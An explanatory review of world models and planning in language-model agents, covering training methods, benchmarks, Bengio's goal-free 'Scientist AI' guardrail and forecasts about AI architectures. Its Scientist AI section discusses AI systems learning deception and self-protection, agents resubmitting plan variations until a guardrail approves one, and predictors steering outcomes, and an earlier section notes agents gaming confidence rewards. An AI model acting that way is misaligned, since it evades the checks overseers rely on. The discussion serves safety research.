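The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss and the second is the prediction error. The weight λ is 1 minus the agent's average reward as a share of the maximum, so it is 0.25 on a task where the agent earns three quarters of the maximum. Prediction therefore matters most on tasks where the agent earns little reward. PaW also concentrates on steps where the agent was uncertain which action to take.

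Web pages are full of details that nobody could predict, such as order numbers. The standard loss for a token with predicted probability p is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit has size 1 − p. PaW uses 1 − p as the loss, which changes the gradient's size to p(1 − p). For a random digit string with p = 0.01, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the string has little effect on training. For an uncertain but learnable token with p = 0.5, it shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.25.

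*Internalizing the Future* trains a 2-billion-parameter model to start each turn by writing a forecast of what will happen and of its own chance of success, then to reason and act. Fine-tuning on this format alone produced forecasts that looked right but were poorly grounded, which the paper calls the "format-capability gap". The researchers therefore added forecasts to the 200 billion tokens of agent records used for training between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They could write these forecasts with hindsight because the records show what happened next.

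Reinforcement learning then rewards forecasts whose key terms turn up later in the run, and rewards honest confidence. If the model states a chance of success q, it receives

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 30%. Stating 30% earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. The average is highest when q equals the true chance. Honesty matters here because the method also rewards the policy for steps at which q is high, and an agent could otherwise raise its reward by sounding confident.

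PaW improved its baselines on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The figures are success rates. GIGPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model and training | Chores | Chores with PaW | Shopping | Shopping with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GIGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
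| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, GIGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

The gains are smaller for the larger model, and neither paper tests anything near the size of a frontier system.

*Internalizing the Future* separates the effect of early training on forecasts from the effect of writing them out. These are average scores on seven question-answering tests that require search, after standard reinforcement learning:

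| Training before fine-tuning | Agent writes no forecast | Agent writes forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent records | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Agent records with forecasts added | 45.2 | 49.1 |

Early training on forecasts helped only when the agent later wrote forecasts. The special rewards raised the score further, to 50.6. The best baseline, which predicted future states but didn't estimate its chance of success, scored 48.7. On competition mathematics the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to 29.5% of problems solved per attempt.

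The two papers seem to conflict on whether an agent needs to write out its forecasts. A PaW agent writes none and still benefits. The papers used different models and introduced prediction at different stages of training, so either difference could explain the results.

### Separate and merged world models

A separate simulator is easier to check. An engineer can save each page WebDreamer predicted, compare it with the page that appeared, and count the errors. If the simulator is poor, the engineer can replace it without retraining the agent, as Gu and colleagues did when they switched from GPT-4o to Dreamer-7B.

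Predicting results with a language model takes extra computation, because the model has to write out every imagined result token by token. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster predictor, a small network that works on numerical summaries of text and takes 0.17 milliseconds per prediction. Given 128 candidates, the network ranked the true next state in its top five 99.7% of the time on puzzles it had trained on. On new kinds of puzzle this fell to 6.6%, barely better than the 3.9% expected from guessing. For now, predicting results in unfamiliar situations seems to require a large language model.

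Keeping the agent and the world model separate can also cause problems. An agent trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's quirks, and an agent that consults a world model may rely on it at the wrong times. Zuo and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which agents with access to a world model did not use it well.

A merged model avoids most of these drawbacks. PaW adds no computation when the agent runs, though the forecasts in *Internalizing the Future* require the agent to generate extra text. But a PaW agent writes no forecast for an overseer to read, and correcting a mistaken expectation means retraining the agent itself. Written forecasts help only if they reflect real predictions and the agent acts on them. The format-capability gap suggests that a model can learn to write convincing forecasts without being able to predict.

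### When an agent loses track of its environment

Predicting the next state also requires knowing the current one. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested how many facts a language-model agent can track accurately. In one environment, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. It keeps written notes on where everything is, updates them after each action, and uses them to choose its next action. A simulator records the true state, so the researchers could check the notes against it at every step.

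Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved every puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more. Tracking each thing must have become harder as the number grew, because errors accumulating at a constant rate would produce a much gentler decline. If the model had the same small, independent chance of losing track of each thing, a 99% success rate with 5 things would fall only to about 96% with 20 (0.99 to the fourth power).

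Song and Cai counted the notes as having failed once their average agreement with the true state fell below one half. In 78% of the failed runs they examined near the boundary, this happened before the agent's first invalid action, typically two steps earlier, and in the rest it happened at the same step. A monitor that checks only for invalid actions would therefore often detect the problem too late. One that compared the agent's expectations with what actually happened might give earlier warning.

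The main experiments used Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and frontier models can probably track far more objects. Song and Cai found that stronger models reach the boundary later, but they still reach it. Ordinary software can track 40 objects without losing track of any, which may be why programs worked so well as world models in ARC-AGI-3.

### Addition or absorption

WebDreamer clearly adds a world model to the language model agent, since the agent consults a simulator before each click. The 2026 work mostly points to the language model absorbing the world model instead. Qwen-AgentWorld can serve as a separate simulator during training, but the trained agent acts without it, and the other methods train the policy itself to predict from the start. Separate world models may last longest in tasks that require tracking state exactly, where they may be programs that the language model writes for itself.

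Large developers are already training language models to predict the results of actions. Meta released its Code World Model for research. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes some of the leading open-weight models, reports using prediction to build practice environments and to prepare a model for agent work. Zuo and colleagues on that team describe the result on agent preparation as "initial validation", and they tested it on a research checkpoint of modest size.

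### The four questions

1. WebDreamer predicts results in a separate call to a language model before each action. An agent that practised in Qwen-AgentWorld needs no simulator when it acts. A PaW agent has learned to predict but writes no forecast, while the agent in *Internalizing the Future* writes one at every turn.
2. GPT-4o's three-level rating scores WebDreamer's imagined pages. The agent in *Internalizing the Future* estimates its own chance of success, and training compares that estimate with whether the final answer was right.
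3. WebDreamer compares a handful of proposed actions. The agent in *Internalizing the Future* usually forecasts the result of one plan, so it has nothing explicit to compare it with.
4. WebDreamer works best looking one page ahead. Qwen-AgentWorld predicts one response at a time, although a practice task can last 50 turns. The forecasts in *Internalizing the Future* can reach the end of the task, but only as a short summary.

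## Bengio's Scientist AI, a world model without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would use a world model to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer and LeCun's planners, it wouldn't use its world model to choose actions. Researchers could use it to test ideas, and developers could use it to check the plans of other AI agents.

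The proposal responds to two ways current training might produce unwanted goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for getting results, so the system may learn to deceive people or protect itself when that helps. A system trained to imitate human writing may also pick up these behaviours, because some people lie or put their own survival first. The Scientist AI would learn to explain such behaviour without copying it.

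### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. A theory generator proposes cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and an "inference machine" uses those explanations to answer questions. Bengio and his colleagues call only the generator a world model, but predicting the result of an action requires both parts.

The generator weighs each theory T by how well it explains the data D and how short it is:

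P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L)

Here L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, so it catches up only if the data are about a thousand times more likely under it than under the rival.

To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over the theories:

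P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate this sum. It could train partly on examples generated from the theories, much as Dreamer's policy trains on imagined play. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields and have yet to show that the methods scale.

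Most of the available data is text, which contains many falsehoods. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would therefore label most of it as a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. The system would then have to infer separately whether the claim is true. If someone asks whether a drug is safe, the system should estimate whether it is safe rather than predict what people would say about it.

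### Why neither part should have goals

According to the 2025 paper, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities and would have no goals. Having a goal here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its designers counted one kind of outcome twice during training.

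Once the data and the starting weights are fixed, every question has a single correct probability. A perfectly trained system therefore could not skew its answers to serve a goal. A real network will only come close to those probabilities, and its errors could in principle hide a goal.

The 2026 paper proposes a training rule, called consequence-invariance, that is meant to prevent this. Developers may penalize the predictor for inaccurate answers, but they may never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer. They also may not choose between two versions based on which led to better results in the world. The rule excludes the training on user approval that most chatbots receive.

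### Checking one action

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose that the patch is for a hospital's records system, and the hospital will accept at most a 1% chance that doctors lose access to the records for an hour. The Scientist AI has two theories, with invented numbers. One holds that the patch is compatible with the hospital's database. It has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of an outage. The other holds that the patch conflicts with the database. It has a weight of 10% and implies a 30% chance. The estimate is

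0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.031

or 3.1%, so the guardrail refuses the patch. A small error in the weights can reverse the decision.

| Weight on the conflict theory | Estimated chance of an outage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Allow |
| 2% | 0.7% | Allow |
| 10% | 3.1% | Refuse |

The top row shows what a system would answer if it used only its most probable theory, and why averaging over theories is safer. But if the correct weight is 10% and the system estimates 2%, it still lets the patch through, while the reverse error keeps a useful patch from the hospital. Developers can leave a margin for such errors or send borderline cases to a person.

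Refusing can also be risky, since an attacker might exploit the hole that the patch would close. The guardrail in the 2026 paper therefore compares acting with not acting. It refuses when

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α

where p₁ is the chance of harm if the action goes ahead and p₀ is the chance if it doesn't. With α = 1, it refuses anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. If the unpatched system has a 0.5% chance of an outage, the patch raises the odds more than sixfold and the guardrail refuses it. If the chance is 5% without the patch, installing it lowers the risk and the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues caution that they designed the rule for cases where doing nothing is the safe choice, and that other cases need separate analysis.

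Risks that are each small enough to pass can also add up, just as the imitator's 1% chance of deleting the backups did over 100 choices. The 2026 paper's safety argument assumes that the total stays acceptable. The paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among actions, but leaves the details to later work.

An agent can also get a harmful plan past the guardrail by submitting many variations until the guardrail wrongly approves one, much as a wide search can find plans that a flawed reward model scores too highly. The 2025 paper says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Limiting how often an agent can resubmit a rejected plan would also help.

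Finally, people have to specify which harms to check for. A question about outages won't reveal that the patch leaks patient records. LeCun's planner would have the same problem with its guardrail costs. The 2026 paper concedes that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It expresses hope that an imperfect definition will be enough, because the definition is used only to block actions and never to train the predictor.

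### What LawZero has built and published

In June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the Scientist AI, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

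The 2025 paper is a research plan. Its short-term goal is a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Its long-term goal is a system trained from scratch, which wouldn't inherit human drives from a language model.

The 2026 paper provides definitions, proofs and a safety argument, but no experiments. It lists requirements for the software that labels text but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves testing to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the paper's central result as a mathematical argument that holds "under clearly stated conditions". Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

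These publications make the idea more precise, but they don't show that a Scientist AI would work. In January 2026 Bengio said he was increasingly confident that it could be done in a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

### Predictions that change the outcome

A predictor with no goals can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

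The 2025 paper suggests asking the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events through its forecasts, but the answer may be wrong about the real world, where people read the forecast and can act on it.

The 2026 paper instead has the predictor estimate the effect of publishing each possible answer q. A consistent answer satisfies

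q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's probability for y given the context x, and "do" means that someone actually publishes q. In the bank example, both 5% and 90% qualify. Ordinary software outside the predictor, which the paper calls a scaffold, would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the answer with less risk of harm. Sometimes no answer qualifies, as when a warning of a traffic jam makes drivers avoid the road. The scaffold can then publish the answer that comes closest.

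This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't remove consequentialism from the whole system, because the scaffold chooses what to publish based on the predicted results of publishing it. The advantage is that people can read and change the rule the scaffold follows.

The paper also offers a formal test of whether a predictor is steering events. If people relabel futures that were equally likely at the start, the predictor's answers should change only in their labels. In one example, a number moves up or down at random, and the forecasts affect the odds of each move. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. But the paper acknowledges that it could still hold the number at zero, which the test would miss.

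### Searching for theories and experiments

Finding a good theory means searching through many bad ones, and the 2025 paper itself describes generating an explanation as an optimization problem. Bengio replies that the Scientist AI searches for theories that fit a fixed set of data, whereas a planner searches for actions that change the world. Changing the world would not help it find a better fit, because the data it has to explain would stay the same.

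That covers the goal that developers train for, but a network might develop a different goal internally. The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses this possibility. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the risk of a named harm by more than a set amount. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that training produces one is at most

C × R

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small, since serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes and training doesn't reward those mistakes.

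They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10^(−20,000).

That tiny number depends on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. One blind spot, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small. So the theorem identifies what researchers need to check but doesn't yet give a usable estimate of the risk.

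Experiments raise a further difficulty because choosing the most informative one means choosing an action for its predicted result, even if that result is only knowledge. The 2025 paper argues that a system can design experiments from probabilities without a reinforcement learning agent. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold handles searches and other tools under written rules, and any learned part that picks a tool must do so to make answers more accurate, not to affect the world. This narrows the goal considerably, but an experiment on a virus can be both informative and dangerous, so the guardrail would still have to check it.

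### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can build a planner from it in a few steps:

1. Give a program a goal and have it list possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

In the server example, such a program could query the predictor for the action that would free the most space. The accurate answer is to delete the backups. The predictor has no goal of deleting anything, but the program using it behaves like the planner with the faulty score.

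Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves. They would use another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, protect access to the system, and support laws and treaties against misuse. They say that technical measures alone won't be enough. The 2026 theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The guardrail offers no protection if someone obtains the predictor and runs it without the guardrail, and a more accurate predictor would make the resulting agent more capable. Keeping the goal separate from the predictor still helps a careful developer, who can read the goal in the program and delete it, whereas a goal that training has spread through a network is much harder to find or remove.

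### Commercial pressure

Developers have good reasons to add the goal and the loop. According to Time, OpenAI and Google are investing heavily in agents because they hope to sell virtual employees. The 2025 paper argues that competition between companies and countries favours increasingly autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop this. Bengio and his co-authors hope that countries will agree on limits more easily if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.

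The 2026 paper adds that companies wouldn't have to give up agents, because a scaffold could act while the predictor had no goals. But they would have to stop training the predictor on the results of its own actions, which is how many current agents learn to complete tasks. The paper argues that a Scientist AI could in principle keep the predictive power of a language model, but doesn't test whether it could compete with one.

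Companies may be more willing to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, since they could keep their existing agents, but they would still have to pay for a second model about as capable as the first. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio calls on companies, governments and AI lab employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, rather than relying on companies to adopt a guardrail voluntarily.

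### The four questions

1. The Scientist AI would predict results in a separate system before an action goes ahead. It would express its theories as statements in ordinary or formal language, which people can read more easily than latent states.
2. The predictor would not rate outcomes as good or bad. A guardrail would compare its estimate of a named harm with a limit that people set. An agent built on the predictor would also have a goal of its own.
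3. The predictor would compare theories, not actions. The guardrail would compare one proposed action with doing nothing, though the agent that proposed it may have considered many others.
4. It could look as far ahead as the question asks. A question about tonight's outage would ignore a data leak next month, and a question about the next ten years would get a less certain answer.

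## Whether planners will displace language models, join them or be absorbed

The Scientist AI would check other agents' plans, so it would supplement a language model. The outcome differs across the other six cases, mostly because researchers chose different kinds of tasks.

| Case | Best result | Domain | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi with a model it had learned | Games with an exact score | Displacement, within games |
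| Dreamer and Genie | Dreamer 4 found diamonds after learning from recordings alone | Minecraft | Displacement in Minecraft, addition in SIMA 2 |
| JEPA | V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials | Short robot movements | Addition |
| Tree search over language models | AlphaProof proved three of six Olympiad problems | Formal mathematics | Addition |
| Reasoning models | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter | Unfamiliar games | Absorption |
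| Training on prediction | One agent's Claw-Eval score rose from 53.6 to 64.9 | Office software | Absorption |
| Scientist AI | A safety theorem with conditions, and no experiments | Checking other agents | Addition |

No case supports the view that planners will displace language models across general work. MuZero and Dreamer 4 choose actions without a language model, but neither was tested against a strong one. MuZero's games require little language, and the Gemma 3 agent that Dreamer 4 beat was not trained in the simulator. JEPA counts as a planner joining language models, despite LeCun's hope that it would displace them, because its robots still need someone to supply subgoals, and researchers have proposed using a language model to do so.

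Text can describe a terminal or a web page almost completely, but it can't describe a wet plate slipping in a robot's grip nearly as well. We should therefore expect language models to absorb planners most fully in work done on a computer, and separate world models to last longest in physical work.

Robots also make the outcomes harder to tell apart. Suppose a language model generates the instruction to put a plate in the lower rack, and a planner then selects the hundreds of small movements that get it there. The planner makes nearly all the choices, but the language model's choices determine what gets done. The most sensible test seems to be which component sets the subgoals, and by that test the planner has joined the language model rather than displaced it.

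IBM's *Beyond language* describes a different division of labour for industrial equipment. Language models read the manuals and write the summaries, while models trained on operating data forecast the effects of a repair and work out the best policy. If the leading general systems worked like this, planners would have displaced language models, because the language model would no longer choose the actions.

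### What the critics of language models predict

In Davos in January 2025, LeCun said he expected a new paradigm of AI architectures within three to five years, or between January 2028 and January 2030, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He predicted that it would displace today's generative systems, at least as the central component. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "Nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" in that role.

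Some of his other statements make weaker claims. In February 2025 he told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). A year later in Davos, he said that training language models, or training on text alone, would never produce it (Fortune, 2026). Someone who expects developers to attach a simulator to a language model could agree with both statements.

By October 2026 he was placing the limits of language models in the physical world. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he described coding and mathematics as predictable tasks that language models do well, and again gave robots and self-driving cars as examples of failure. He still maintained that any system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must predict the consequences of its actions. The experiments with web pages and terminals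 support that requirement, but they met it by training language models to make these predictions.

Other supporters of world models disagree about how close these models would bring AI to general intelligence. The Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that LeCun considers a world model one essential part of an intelligent system, while Hafner thinks a system that could represent the rules of the world would be very close to general intelligence. Hafner says the main thing missing is temporal abstraction, the ability to predict how events will unfold without simulating every instant. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that scaling up world models will reproduce the richness of human thought. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that people will use "world model" as a label for everything AI still lacks.

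David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero and MuZero, objects instead that language models are limited because they learn from human knowledge. In the April 2025 paper "The Era of Experience", he and Richard Sutton called for agents that learn from their own experience and adapt over months or years. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, world models are central to their proposal because agents would use them to predict the results of their actions. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence".

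*Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable is committed to reinforcement learning. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for learning without human knowledge. AlphaZero could start from the rules of chess and random play, but AlphaStar had far more possible actions to choose from and began by imitating human games. An agent that writes contracts or runs a laboratory has even more.

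Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it acts. They call this the "big world hypothesis". They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, practising in Genie or Qwen-AgentWorld can help an agent only up to a point, and their argument counts against some world-model programmes as well as language models.

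Continual learning, which both Silver and Sutton want, is separate from planning. A language model that updated its own weights while it worked would address much of their complaint while remaining a language model. So doubting today's models doesn't necessarily mean favoring explicit planning. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, also emphasizes continual learning. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond language models, according to The Decoder, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm.

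Demis Hassabis is between the two camps. Asked about the limits of language models, he said there were probably one or two more breakthroughs to come, and gave continual learning as an example, according to the background notes for Manifold's prediction market question *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* Fortune reports that in January 2026 he put human-level AI five to ten years away. His company's work on SIMA 2 fits the forecast that planners will join language models.

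### Researchers who expect language models to go further

Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued in a discussion with LeCun that language models can still improve a lot. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI agree with him, according to The Decoder. These researchers know about unreleased results, but their employers have staked their businesses on this forecast. LeCun, Silver and Sutton likewise all run companies that depend on language models falling short.

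*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes language models that learn to reason in latent states as well as in text. Today, a model that writes out its reasoning passes information from one step to the next largely as tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). The network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so feeding that state back into the network would pass on much more information.

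They thought developers hadn't adopted the technique because it makes training less efficient. A model learning from text can train on every position in a passage at once, but it has to compute latent thoughts one after another. They forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027.

If that happens, the language model itself would predict and compare outcomes without putting them into words, which is part of what LeCun wants a JEPA to do. This would be the most complete form of absorption and the hardest for an outsider to notice.

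### A survey and some prediction markets

In the most cited survey on this question, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 67% of the survey's 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

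The result is evidence of widespread doubt, but it is little evidence about planners. "Current approaches" covers more than language models, and someone who expected a language model with a better memory to succeed could have answered "unlikely". According to The Decoder, the accompanying panel report listed several problems, including no continual learning, no structured memory of past events and weak long-term planning, which is the only one of these three that a planner would directly address.

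Corporate researchers, who have the best access to frontier systems, were a small minority of respondents. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about, so those who answered on a topic may have been unusually interested in it. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before the ARC-AGI-3 results and most of the research on training language models to predict the effects of their actions.

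Most forecasting questions about the architecture of future systems don't separate the three outcomes. In November 2024, the community forecast on Matthew_Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, was 95%, from 267 forecasters. MuZero, Dreamer and JEPA all use deep learning, so the answer would be "yes" even if LeCun were completely right.

Questions about transformers have a similar problem, because world models can use transformers too. Dreamer 4 is a transformer, and so is V-JEPA 2's encoder. The Metaculus question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art…* asks whether transformers will lead on most tests of language processing on 1 January 2027. Its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024, according to a copy of the question, to 98% by November 2025. The rise suggests growing confidence in transformers for language tasks, though only 13 people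 had forecast by the first date and 20 by the second.

The Manifold question is more directly relevant. It gives 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 38% to a paradigm shift such as JEPA, 7% to transformers scaling best as they are, and 5% to another kind of large foundation model. But very few people have traded on it, so one determined trader could change these numbers a lot. Another thinly traded Manifold market, *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, puts the probability at 31%.

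It would be better to ask which component chooses the actions. A Manifold question on whether the first general AI will be a transformer shows how much the rules can matter. Under its rules, a system that looks up documents is judged by its core model alone, and a hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention, the transformer's method for combining information from different tokens, does more than half of that combining. A language model and a planner could both satisfy this rule.

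### How earlier predictions turned out

LeCun's best-known claim about what language models would never do is that even a vastly more powerful one wouldn't learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. He said this on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. About a year later, GPT-4 could handle such questions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024), so a model can evidently infer a fact that no single text states. But describing how a table moves is much easier than moving one, and the robots that couldn't load a dishwasher are closer to LeCun's concern.

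His argument that errors must accumulate with each token has also been a poor forecast, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued one aim for days. His prediction from Davos is still unresolved, although developers have so far kept language models at the centre of their leading general systems.

Many people in 2023 expected tree search to drive the next advance in reasoning. In June, Hassabis told *Wired* that Gemini would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. In November, after press reports of an OpenAI project called Q-star, Nathan Lambert guessed in his newsletter *Interconnects* that Q-star searched over trees of reasoning steps and scored them with a reward model.

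DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up, then trained R1 to reason in a single long chain. OpenAI has never fully explained how it trained its own reasoning models, so R1 shows only that a developer can build a reasoning model without tree search. Hassabis was partly right, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo also used, became central to training reasoning models. Search is still used in AlphaProof and, more loosely, in systems that try several solutions in parallel.

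AAAI also asked its survey respondents how much symbolic AI (methods based on explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would need. Of those who gave an estimate, 61.8% said at least half. A few months later, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary English. The respondents seem to have underestimated what a network could do without built-in logic, although Olympiad problems are only one kind of reasoning, and language models also write and run programs, which are symbolic.

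The ARC-AGI-3 designers made a better prediction, that models would absorb the best ideas from outside harnesses. Optimists about language models also have a mixed record. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that general AI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that even Astra is general AI.

Overall, the critics' predictions have held up poorly on tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and much better on physical skills. That record is a reason to discount new claims that language models can't plan on a computer, but we can't infer from it whether the models will learn to handle objects.

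### What the money shows

Three companies associated with world models and reinforcement learning have raised a total of $3.13 billion. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion, according to IBM. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn describes that round as the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own or back most of the leading American laboratories. They planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend the three companies' combined total in about a day and a half. Quartz calls world models "a side bet", and these figures support that description.

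But these figures are only roughly comparable. The $725 billion pays mostly for buildings, chips and other equipment, which also run cloud services and advertising and could train a world model as easily as a language model. Some of it supports Genie and other world-model research inside these companies. The start-ups' money has to last several years and pays for salaries as well as computers. NVIDIA has invested in AMI Labs and World Labs but also sells chips to the language-model companies, so we can't tell from its investments which approach it expects to win.

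Spending is also a poor guide to which idea is right. LeWorldModel cost little to train, and a better method could show its promise long before anyone spent billions on it. Money would matter more after that, because if a start-up found a planner that worked on general tasks, the large laboratories could afford to copy it, attach it to their existing models or use its output as training data. Planners are therefore more likely to join language models or be absorbed into them than they would be if every company started with the same resources.

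### A forecast in steps

Several things must happen for a planner to displace language models. The separate estimates below of how likely each is are rough judgements based on the seven cases, for January 2030, when LeCun's five years end.

| Step | Chance, if the previous steps happen |
|---|---|
| A planner with a separate world model clearly beats language models at some commercially important work | 60% |
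| Its advantage extends to general work, including software and office tasks | 20% |
| Developers let the planner choose the actions, instead of having a language model consult it or learn from it | 35% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 4%. The first step is the most likely because language models are weak at handling objects and a planner has already beaten a robot model trained by imitation. The second is much less likely because language models already predict the behaviour of office software fairly well and are improving quickly. The third is doubtful because developers have repeatedly trained networks to do what a separate search once did. Doubling the last two estimates would give 17%, which is still unlikely but too large to ignore.

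These steps leave out the chance that something other than a planner displaces language models, such as an agent from Ineffable or Oak Lab that learns continually and never imitates human text. Including that chance would add a few percentage points at most, since neither company has yet shown such an agent doing general work.

If planners don't displace language models, they may either join them, as a separate world model or search procedure that runs while the system is acting, or be absorbed into them. In robots, they will probably run separately. For work on a computer, absorption looks more likely, although programs that a language model writes for itself are hard to classify. When Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze, a separate planner ran alongside the language model, which counts as joining under a strict definition. But no engineer had built that planner, and Astra had done almost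 as well as possible on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to run code.

The best evidence that planners are displacing language models would be a system that gets the top score on a broad test of software and office work, and keeps most of that score when engineers remove its language model. Earlier signs would include a JEPA planner from AMI Labs that chose its own subgoals throughout an hour-long task, or a large laboratory switching its biggest training run from text to predicting video or latent states.

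If planners joined language models, developers would start to describe a simulator or value model that runs as part of the product. The computation needed for a task would rise with the number of outcomes the system simulated, and switching off the simulator would noticeably lower the system's success rate. Household robots that follow a language model's instructions but use a learned planner to grasp objects would be an early commercial example.

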